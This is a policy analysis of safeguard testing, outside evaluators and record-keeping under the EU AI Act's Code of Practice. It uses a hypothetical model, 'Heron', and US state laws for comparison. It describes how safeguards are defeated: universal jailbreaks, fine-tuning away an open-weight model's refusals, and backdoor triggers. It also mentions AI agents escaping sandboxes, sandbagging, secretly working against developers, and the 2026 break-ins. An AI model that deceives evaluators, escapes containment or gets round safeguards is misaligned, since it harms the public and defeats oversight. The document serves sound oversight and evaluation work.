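p_pre is the chance of success after a given time without safeguards, and p_post is the chance after the same time with them. Suppose that Heron's criminal group needs answers to 60 requests, gets two a day, and has a 25% chance of success once it has them all. Without safeguards, it reaches that 25% chance after 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 45 days, it does so after 75.

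The delay reduces risk only because some attackers give up. Suppose 20 groups try each year, and a quarter of those that persist succeed. If 40% would persist for 30 days, an average of two attacks succeed each year (20 × 0.4 × 0.25). If only 5% would persist for 75 days, the average falls to one every four years (20 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.25 a year). To find how much danger the safeguarded model adds, the developer subtracts the number of attacks that would succeed without any AI model, then multiplies the result by the damage per attack.

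The persistence figures in such a calculation are expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Under Measure 3.4 of the Code, a company may instead describe the risk in words, such as "moderate". Numbers still seem preferable, even poor ones, because the AI Office can challenge an assumption that 5% of attackers would persist for 75 days, but a word like "moderate" gives it little to challenge.

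A more serious objection is that one person can publish a jailbreak that everybody else can use. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak for Heron, the 45 days shrink to almost nothing and the expected number of attacks climbs back towards two a year. Protection then depends on how well the developer responds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore recommends continuous testing or a standing bounty after release, so that the developer notices the change in time. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk passed the acceptable limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so their one-month deadline for developers to fix the problem left enough time.

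That margin exists because their attackers need weeks or months of help. Clymer and colleagues admit that the method does not suit harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly. Heron's scenario may involve such a harm, since the model could complete the attack on the hospital company in one night. For cyber offence, a developer needs safeguards that respond in minutes, or must limit who can use the dangerous functions.

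### Models that anyone can download

Most of this reasoning fails for an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes, because users can cheaply train its refusals away. The institute's trends report adds that users can switch off any filter and that the developer cannot patch their copies. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In SecureBio's tests, even the best open-weight model refused less than half of the dangerous prompts, though this rate hardly matters if an attacker is prepared to retrain the model.

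Red teaming such a model therefore means trying to retrain it. Testers get the weights, suitable training data and a computing budget that matches the expected attacker's. They train the model in stages and measure its dangerous abilities after each one to find out how much training it takes to bring those abilities out. A company that keeps its weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model through an online service needs a similar test, because such access can also weaken safeguards, the institute warns.

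Refusal training does badly in these tests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that earlier methods had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. To keep dangerous knowledge out from the start, the researchers removed texts on dual-use biology from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps.

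Other evidence is less encouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* finds that fine-tuning models trained on biological data can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. In October 2026 the UK institute found that filtering was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. These results may differ from those for language models because a model of biological sequences can infer much of what is missing from related sequences, whereas a language model that was never trained on a laboratory technique has less information from which to infer it. Even then, a user could paste the missing text into a prompt, so a thorough test should also give the model relevant documents.

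Under Measure 5.1, a signatory has to consider its release strategy when it chooses safeguards, and for published weights this should mean a much larger safety margin. Attackers can use fine-tuning methods developed after the weights are published, when the developer can no longer repair and retest the model. One of the measure's examples partly addresses this problem by having a company first offer the model only through its own service, where it can watch how people attack it before deciding whether to publish the weights.

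## Independent evaluators and the access they need

A developer that tests its own model also decides when it has tested enough, usually while working toward a release date. Signatories to the Code therefore commit, under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's text, to having qualified independent external evaluators test the model as well.

This commitment comes from the Code. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, but the AI Office ties them to the Act. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, calls their involvement "a key element" in dealing with systemic risks and cites Article 55(1)(b). That paragraph leaves the method of risk assessment open, so a non-signatory such as Meta can still argue that it does not need outside evaluators, but it would have to convince the AI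 Office, which has already taken the opposite view.

### When a signatory needs outside testers

The outside evaluation is part of the full assessment, so it has to happen before release. The commitment applies to each systemic risk separately, so Heron's developer needs evaluators who know biology for the weapons risk and hacking for cyber offence. One organisation could do both if it had the staff. The evaluators' tests must meet the same standards of rigour, elicitation and safeguard testing as the developer's own.

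The Code makes two exceptions. The first is for similarly safe models. The second is for a company that fails to find a qualified evaluator, provided that it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. If Heron's developer opened a call on 8 March 2027, the call would close on 2 April, leaving three weeks to choose an evaluator, agree a contract and check the evaluator's security before testing starts on 26 April.

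If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, that means a wider safety margin. The developer must also justify to the AI Office its use of the exception.

A company could abuse this exception by making an offer that nobody would accept, such as one week of access with no fee and no right to publish. Appendix 3.5 does not explicitly require the offer to be reasonable, but it requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access, time and resources, and the Code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves the Code's purpose. An offer of less than the company would owe an evaluator should therefore not count as a search for one.

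### Who counts as qualified and independent

Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk they assess and be skilled and experienced in running model evaluations. They also need adequate information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. Those who could get access to unreleased weights may face background checks.

The Code's glossary defines an independent external evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its associated companies. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control.

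A fee does not automatically make an evaluator dependent. If it did, hardly anyone except governments and charities could do the work. But suppose Heron's developer pays €500,000 each to two firms, one with an annual income of €5 million and the other with €700,000. The first can afford to lose the client, while an unwelcome report could put the second out of business. The Code sets no threshold that would distinguish between them.

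On 15 July 2026, at an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants responded positively but raised questions and concerns, and they suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The office replied at the workshop and in a report released in October. It says the report gives its current views, which may change as the field develops, so developers can treat the report as a guide to what the office will look for but cannot rely on it as a rule.

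Independence is better measured with a score than a yes-or-no test, because it is a matter of degree. Skill and independence should each have a separate minimum score rather than be added into a single total, since a brilliant team that cannot risk offending its client could otherwise outscore a competent, more independent one.

The office selected participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them were probably commenting on criteria that the office will later use to judge them. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop, the scoring covers only evaluators that companies engage, not experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

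### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An independent evaluator can still miss a danger if the company gives it too little access to the model. The Code calls for "adequate" access but doesn't specify how much that is. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access and what evaluators can do with each.

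With black-box access, evaluators send inputs to the model and read its outputs. They may also get its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), a helpful-only version and a way to switch off the filters. This access is enough to find many dangerous abilities and some jailbreaks, and the chain of thought can help evaluators tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

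Black-box testing is poor at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular input. Suppose someone has tampered with Heron's training so that it refuses nothing when a prompt contains a certain string of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such strings. Evaluators who tried a million a day would need about 572 years to test them all.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. They can also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. If Heron answers a question about a pathogen correctly 2% of the time, evaluators who ask 50 times have a 36% chance of never seeing the correct answer (0.98^50). With log-probabilities, they can calculate the 2% directly. This calculation works best for short answers with one correct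 wording, and much less well for a hacking task that a model could complete in thousands of ways.

With white-box access, evaluators can see and change everything inside the model, including its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an input) and its gradients (which show how small changes would affect the result). They can use gradients to search for inputs that trigger hidden behaviour instead of guessing them one by one. They can also train a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in the activations, to detect signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. Either method can fail, but both give evaluators evidence that the model's answers alone cannot provide.

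Charnock and colleagues combine these depths with information and time to define three access levels. They match these levels to the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

| Access level | Model access and information | Time | Standard in the Code | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, minimal | At least 20 business days | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
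| AL2 | Grey-box, substantial | At least 20 business days | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box, comprehensive | More than 20 business days | More innovative than the state of the art | Major jumps, when release depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the Code, which seems too low for a new frontier model. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations in a full assessment to be at least state of the art, and Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning as one way to draw out a model's abilities. Evaluators cannot fine-tune a model with only the black-box access of AL1. AL1 is suitable for minor updates, but these will often count as "similarly safe" and need no outside evaluation.

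AL2 is therefore a better starting point, and Charnock and colleagues consider it clearly feasible for companies. The Code also allows for deeper access, since Appendix 3.4 lists activations and gradients among what evaluation teams should get "as appropriate". In January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### Information, time and computing power

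The Code entitles outside evaluators to the same kinds of resources as internal teams. The information they get should include the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), relevant training data and earlier test results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.

A company may confirm only that its own results do not contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR, or it may share full internal reports and transcripts. With the full records, the evaluator could discover that a low score came from a broken tool.

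Outside evaluators have often had far less time than the 20 business days the Code gives as an example. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a few days, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely build new ones or repeat those that failed. Anthropic may still have kept its commitment, because the figure is an example and an exemption could have applied.

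Companies have a legitimate reason to resist longer testing. A model can change a lot in its last month of development, so evaluators who start early may not be testing the version the public will get. A sensible compromise would be to give evaluators an early version for the full 20 days, then a few more days to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

Evaluators also need enough computing power for long runs and repeats. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts at the UK institute's simulated company network, using 100 million tokens each, would cost $10,000. The hundred runs needed for a reasonably precise success rate would cost $100,000 for one test of one model. A small non-profit could not pay that regularly, but the Code requires signatories to provide the computing budget.

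Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, a developer could adjust its model or filter to the test questions and improve its next score without making the model safer. In cyber evaluations, though, the developer may need to watch the traffic to stop an agent that escapes. The evaluators can solve this by permitting only automated monitoring for attacks on outside systems.

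### Access for researchers after release

A few weeks of testing before release will not find everything, so Measure 3.5 gives outside evaluators a separate right of access once a model is on the market. For each systemic risk, signatories must give an "adequate number" of evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chains of thought, if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This duty does not apply to similarly safe models.

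The company selects these researchers but must publish its criteria. It can set stricter criteria for access to the version without safeguards, because that version would be valuable to a criminal. It may use the researchers' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it needs their express permission to train its models on their tests.

The measure also protects researchers from legal or technical retaliation, such as a lawsuit or a blocked account. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would materially increase the risk.

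If a researcher tells Heron's developer about a universal jailbreak on 1 September 2027, the developer can normally delay publication until 13 October. This gives it six weeks to repair the filter, and the researcher knows the finding will not stay secret indefinitely. If the developer cannot fix the fault by then, it has a reasonable case for more time, but it could also be tempted to call any embarrassing result dangerous to delay publication further.

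These protections cover only the evaluators a company has accepted, so a student who finds the same jailbreak through an ordinary account has no such promise. It is also unclear whether the 30-day limit applies to evaluators who test a model before release, so their right to publish depends largely on their contracts.

### Conflicts of interest, scarce skills and security

Before release, the developer chooses the evaluator and often pays it. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote two California laws on AI auditors, warning that such contracts can create a conflict of interest. Without lying, an evaluator may interpret a doubtful result in the developer's favor because it hopes for another contract. The developer can also stop inviting the evaluators that cause it the most trouble.

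The Code offers some protection. A signatory has to explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office and include any available reports from the evaluator, as far as confidentiality allows. An evaluator with several clients also depends less on any one of them. These safeguards make a dishonest report less likely, but the company still chooses its evaluator. Under a stronger arrangement, developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would appoint the evaluators and pay them from it. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. The paper argues that access is only a first step, because companies need not disclose their decisions about what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing.

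A public body would still have to find enough qualified people. AI companies' announcements repeatedly name the same few evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The money could train many evaluators, but the partnership also shows why independence is hard to judge. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, yet it earns money by helping businesses use AI and is now investing alongside the company it will evaluate.

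Deep access also carries security risks. Evaluators could leak ways to bypass the filters, misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or pass one company's methods to a rival. Someone who sees enough log-probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can keep the weights on their own servers, let evaluators work through a controlled interface or on site, and record what they do. Other industries already use temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements with their auditors. These safeguards address most of the security concerns about grey-box access. White-box access needs more caution, because some of the tools that would make it safer are still slow and cumbersome.

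### Government institutes as testers

Government institutes seem well placed to serve as independent evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do not depend on developers' fees. Governments also know which nuclear or biological details should stay secret, while private evaluators have to use substitute questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of how the safeguards work and where they are weak. The institutes used this access to find faults that the companies could fix.

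The Code's definition doesn't exclude public bodies, so a test by either institute could probably satisfy Appendix 3.5 for the risks the test covers. But neither institute works for the EU or has to test a model in time for a European deadline. If the UK institute decided to concentrate on cyber risks, a signatory would still need another evaluator to test for manipulation.

Public institutes that are independent of companies can still face political pressure. The US government has an interest in the success of American laboratories, and it has already influenced the release of GPT-5.6. The institutes also depend on companies' goodwill for early access to models, and one that published a harsh report might receive the next model later. They are probably best used for tests that need secret knowledge and as a source of common methods. According to UK AISI, several institutes have already agreed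 guidance for third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out models' abilities.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after that summer's break-ins by AI agents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with long-term, employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents. They can follow a model through training and ask the engineers what worries them, which evaluators cannot do in three weeks of access through an interface.

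Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

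Not every evaluator gets these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio is at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A veto over publication is hard to reconcile with an independent check, even if the company never uses it, because readers cannot know whether any reports have been withheld.

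OpenAI announced its programme a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo will study whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks.
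- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings.

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics say that OpenAI has not delivered it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its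 relationships with the assessors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. The access is deeper than most evaluators have had before, but an employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues would struggle to discover a problem that the company had overlooked or preferred not to discuss.

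Giving evaluators full employee-like access would not be enough to satisfy Appendix 3.5. OpenAI's four assessments mostly concern whether its models behave as intended and whether anyone would notice if they did not, so they bear on the risk of loss of control. The company still needs qualified outside evaluators to assess the risks from biological weapons, cyber offence and manipulation, unless an exception applies.

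The Code could still come to require embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on the state of the art in the practice. Topics include how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish, when a company may redact their reports and whether individual evaluators should rotate. If the AI Office concludes that assessing loss of control reliably requires evaluators inside the company, it can argue that signatories must already provide that access, because they have promised evaluations that are at least state of the art.

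## What must be written down, and for how long it must be kept

Most outside evaluators leave when their tests are over, and the AI Office sees few of a company's own tests, so the Office depends on the company's written records to judge a test later. The AI Act and the Code create four layers of these records.

| Record | What it contains | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53 and Annex XI) | Testing process, evaluation results, adversarial testing | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
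| Model Report (Commitment 7) | The company's whole case for release, with results and samples | AI Office | By the release date in most cases, then after each update |
| Further documentation (Measure 10.1) | Detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, plus key decisions | AI Office | On request |
| Published summary (Measure 10.2) | A high-level account of the risks and safeguards | Everyone | No date set |

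Only the technical documentation is required by the statute itself, so it is the only record that Meta and other non-signatories clearly must keep. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to document a model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation" and to keep the documentation up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. Its first section applies to every general-purpose model, and its second only to those with systemic risk. The second section requires a provider to describe in detail how it evaluated the model and with what results, how it conducted adversarial testing, how it adapted the model (for instance by fine-tuning), and how the surrounding software components fit together.

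The Commission can amend Annex XI by delegated act as technology develops, so it could probably require fuller test records without a new law.

The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) reproduces the Code of Practice's transparency chapter, under which Measure 10.1 covers the documentation listed in the second section of Annex XI. A signatory can therefore use one file for both Measure 10.1 and the Annex. Measure 10.1 doesn't mention adversarial testing, but red teaming is a method of model evaluation under the Code, so the file has to describe it.

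Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk management, and of their reasons for relying on a particular method. They don't have to gather this information in one place until the AI Office asks for it. Leaving it in meeting minutes, emails and engineers' notes until then is convenient, but makes the information easy to lose.

The weakest documentation requirement is the published summary. Under the European Commission's text of Measure 10.2, signatories must publish shortened versions of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model. Publication seems necessary for most frontier models,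 since outside researchers often find faults that a small regulator would miss. But under this wording, a company could argue that publication is never necessary because the AI Office already has the full report.

### What the Model Report must contain about the tests

The Model Report is the most detailed account of testing that the AI Office receives without having to request it. Suppose Heron's developer tests the model's hacking ability with 200 tasks. It runs each task ten times on three versions of the model: an early checkpoint, a helpful-only version and the version it plans to release.

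Under Measure 7.3, the developer must describe how it conducted this evaluation, what the tasks were, how it scored them and how it drew out Heron's abilities. It must also compare the scores with any human baselines and across model versions and test settings. Reporting only that Heron "solved 65% of the tasks" would not be enough, because a model that averages 10% per attempt can reach that score if the developer counts a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds.

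The report must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have fully drawn out its abilities. If the helpful-only version solves 40% of the tasks and the release version solves 3%, Heron's safety depends almost entirely on its refusals and filters, and the AI Office would know to read the red-team results first.

Measure 7.3 requires "all results" relevant to understanding the systemic risks, which should prevent a company from leaving out an alarming test. The company still decides which results are relevant, so the AI Office may never hear of a test the company considered a failed experiment.

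For each relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. It must also include any run that materially helps to explain a risk. So if Heron escaped from its sandbox in one of 6,000 runs, the developer would have to include that run even if the random sample had missed it.

The report also describes the access and other resources that internal teams and outside evaluators received. A finding that Heron is harmless deserves less weight if the evaluators had four days and no helpful-only version. The company can instead arrange for the outside evaluators to send this information directly to the AI Office when the company submits its own report. This seems better, because a company has little reason to emphasize how limited the evaluators' access was.

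Measure 7.4 requires the company to include evaluators' reports, but the evaluators keep control over their publication, and including a report does not mean that the company endorses it. The measure covers only "available" reports, so a company whose evaluator gave its findings only orally might have none to submit.

Finally, Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Heron's developer might write that its case depends on experts needing at least 40 hours to get past the cyber filter. If a researcher then did it in three hours, the developer would have reasonable grounds to update the report and could hardly claim that the finding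 was unimportant.

### Six thousand transcripts and five samples

The example evaluation produces 200 × 10 × 3 = 6,000 transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one run, including the instructions, the model's messages, the commands it ran and their output. Five sample transcripts are less than 0.1% of the total.

A sample this small can show the AI Office what the tasks looked like but is a poor way to find mistakes. If a broken tool spoiled 120 of the runs (2%) and lowered Heron's score, five random transcripts would have only about a 10% chance of including a spoiled run. The AI Office would need about 150 transcripts for a 95% chance.

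If the developer draws five transcripts from all 6,000, there is also a 13% chance that none comes from the helpful-only version, which is more informative than the others. Treating each version as a separate evaluation and supplying 15 samples would avoid this, but the Code does not define what counts as a single evaluation.

For these reasons, the most useful part of the rule may be the company's duty to provide "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples, beyond the first five, if the AI Office asks. The company can do this properly only if it still has all 6,000 transcripts. If it kept only the five it submitted and a few that its engineers found interesting, it could not draw a random sample from the rest. Rerunning the evaluation would produce new transcripts, but these would not show what happened in the original runs.

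Measure 10.1 of the Code requires only a detailed description of each evaluation, including its results and strategies. No measure expressly requires a signatory to keep its complete raw logs, but keeping them seems prudent because the AI Office has the right to ask for more.

The company also draws the samples itself, so the AI Office has to trust that the draw was random. Two steps that the Code does not require could easily solve this. The company would number its transcripts and send the AI Office a cryptographic fingerprint of the full set, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. The AI Office would then choose which transcripts to sample by number.

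### What a later rerun would need

The AI Office, or a new team at the company, may want to repeat an evaluation because the result looks doubtful. A written description is rarely enough to do that. The table compares what a team would need to rerun Heron's hacking evaluation with what the Code requires the developer to record.

| Needed for a rerun | What the Code explicitly requires |
|---|---|
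| The exact model snapshots, including the helpful-only one | A description of the architecture and of versions released or in use |
| The system prompt from the test | Heron's system prompt in the Model Report; otherwise a description of the test |
| Tools, scaffolding and the simulated network | A description of how the developer drew out Heron's abilities |
| The 200 tasks | A description, plus whatever the samples show |
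| The grader, including its code and answer key | A description of the scoring |
| Settings, such as token limits and random seeds | A description of how the developer ran the evaluation |

A small omission from the description of a test can spoil a rerun. If the description gives a limit of 10 million tokens per run but doesn't mention that the software restarted Heron whenever it got stuck, a second team could follow the description exactly and get a much lower score, without knowing whether the original result was wrong or they had made a mistake.

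The gap is narrower than it appears in the table, because evaluations in a full assessment must also be reproducible, and nobody can reproduce a test once the company has deleted its data and code. A company that lost its grader a week after the tests would struggle to show it had met this requirement. But the Code does not state how long an evaluation must stay reproducible, so a company that deleted its grader after three years would have a better defence.

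Even a careful company can't preserve everything. If another developer's model graded the answers, that developer may withdraw it, and old software may not run on new machines. In such cases the raw transcripts are more useful than the test setup, because a new grader can score them again without access to the original model. If METR had kept only the final scores from its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, nobody could have checked how much its rule on cheating affected the results.

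### How much detail is enough

The Code lists the topics a Model Report must cover, but a company could address each in one vague sentence. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives a better idea of what adequate documentation looks like. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and the standard includes a short template that companies can fill in.

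Under STREAM, a company should first explain which dangerous ability the test measures, how that ability relates to a real threat, and whether the result could by itself rule the danger in or out. It should show an example question and say who wrote and checked the answers. It should state which version of the model it tested and how that version differs from the one it released. It should also report the statistical uncertainty of its results and, for any human baseline, give details of who took part.

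The most valuable part of STREAM covers the interpretation of results. A company should explain what result would have changed its conclusion. It should decide this before testing, as with the passing mark for a red-team exercise.

Published reports have often fallen short of this standard. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, five developers reported no elicitation methods. They would have failed the part of STREAM on elicitation, however good their testing was. OpenAI's "where relevant" would also have earned little credit.

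STREAM is a standard for public reports, and a confidential Model Report can go into more detail. A sensible minimum would therefore be for a Model Report to answer every question in STREAM, and for the public summary to omit an answer only when publishing it would create a specific danger. STREAM focuses on benchmarks, so a company would have to adapt it for red teaming and long agent tasks, where the tools and how cheating is handled matter more than the wording of a question.

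### What records make possible

Complete records make it harder to report selectively. Suppose Heron's Model Report describes 6,000 runs, but the developer's logs contain 7,400. There may be an innocent reason, such as a server failure that ruined a batch. But somebody has to explain the other 1,400 runs, and the AI Office can check whether Heron did better in them. Tests that nobody recorded won't appear in the logs, so this works best when the test software records every run automatically and engineers can't switch the recording off.

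After an accident, test records help investigators establish what the company could have known. If a customer's agent built on Heron breaks into a hospital network, investigators can search the test transcripts for the same sequence of steps. If that sequence appeared in 30 test runs, the developer missed or ignored a warning. If it never appeared, the test tasks were probably too narrow. The two findings call for different fixes, and investigators could not tell from a summary score which one was needed.

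Anthropic discovered its models' three break-ins in the summer of 2026 only because it had kept records of past evaluation runs, including runs that had seemed unremarkable at the time.

A recital in the Code warns that the information behind a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it, and concludes that companies must document relevant information beforehand. Measure 9.2 requires a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed, which a company will struggle to write if it has logged only final scores.

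Records also establish who decided what. A signatory can most easily meet the Code's rules on internal responsibility by giving risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. If that executive objected to Heron's release and the head of product overruled the objection, a record would show it. Without one, everyone involved can later say that the release was a collective judgement. Measure 10.1 covers "key decisions" but does not expressly require companies to record dissent. This is a weakness because an internal objection is often the best sign that a risk was foreseeable.

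### How long each record must last

The EU's two main retention periods are ten years and five years, but they start at different times and apply to different people. American state laws mostly use five years.

| Rule | Who keeps the record | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 54(3)(b) | EU representative of a provider outside the EU | Technical documentation under Annex XI | 10 years after the model is placed on the market |
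| Code, Measure 10.1 | Signatory | Descriptions of the model, its integration into systems, evaluations and safeguards | 10 years after the model is placed on the market |
| Code, Measure 9.4 | Signatory | Information about serious incidents | 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer | Anything redacted from required public documents | 5 years |
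| California | Frontier developer | Anything redacted from required public documents | 5 years |
| Illinois | Frontier developer | Anything redacted from required public documents | 5 years |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developer | Unredacted audit reports | As long as a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |

Article 53 sets no number of years. In the Act's 2024 text, published by the Future of Life Institute, the ten-year period applies to the authorised representative, whom a provider from outside the EU must appoint before it places a model on the EU market. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation available to the authorities for that period. It must also verify that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its duties under Article 55. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and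 immediately tell the AI Office why.

Oddly, an American company's representative has an explicit duty to keep the documents for ten years, but Article 53 states no retention period for a European developer that has not signed the Code. That developer still cannot safely discard the documents, because it must be able to produce them on request. The statute would be clearer if the same period applied to everyone.

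For signatories, Measure 10.1 sets the ten-year period. If Heron goes on the market on 7 June 2027, its developer must keep the evaluation documentation until at least 7 June 2037. The Code sets no retention period for the Model Report, though Measure 10.1 covers much of the same information. The ten-year rule comes before the paragraph on key decisions, so it may not cover them. A developer that updates the Model Report must add a changelog with a version number and date, but the Code does not expressly require it to keep the old version. A cautious company would keep all of these records for ten years.

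The different starting points matter most when an incident happens late in a model's life. Suppose Heron is involved in a serious incident on 1 March 2036 and the developer writes its last document about it on 1 September. It must keep that document until at least September 2041. But it could delete its descriptions of the original evaluations in June 2037, and for the next four years it would have records of the incident but not of the tests that failed to predict it. The Code should probably have extended the longer period automatically after an incident.

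New York came close to adopting the strictest rule on test records. An earlier version of its bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have required large developers to record their specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written after the governor signed the original law in December 2025, described the law's documentation duty as more prescriptive than California's approach.

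An amendment has since removed that duty. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the original article. The new section on transparency has no equivalent rule on test records. Instead, developers must keep for five years whatever they redact from the documents that the section requires them to publish.

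This duty is much smaller. A developer that describes an evaluation in two published sentences and redacts nothing does not have to keep any records under it, even if it has 6,000 transcripts on its servers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's and California's transparency report requirements as identical, so California has the same gap.

Illinois has the same five-year rule for redacted information, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers must also publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The audit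 checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so the report may contain few details of individual tests. The Code's requirements for evaluation records therefore go further than those of any of the three state laws, but they apply only to companies that have chosen to sign it.

### Secrets, dangerous content, privacy, lawsuits and cost

Companies' most obvious objection is that test records reveal trade secrets, such as how a model works and where its safeguards are weak. The law therefore limits who can see the records. Article 53(7) applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to everything the authorities obtain under Article 53, expressly including trade secrets, and the Code's recitals do the same for information that signatories submit. In return, signatories give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, except those national security laws require.

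An AI Office that stored full red-team logs from every leading developer would be an attractive target for hackers, who could learn how to get past all the developers' filters from a single theft. The confidentiality rules that bind officials wouldn't prevent this. That is a good reason to leave the most detailed records with the companies and have officials inspect them there when necessary, but the companies should still be required to keep them.

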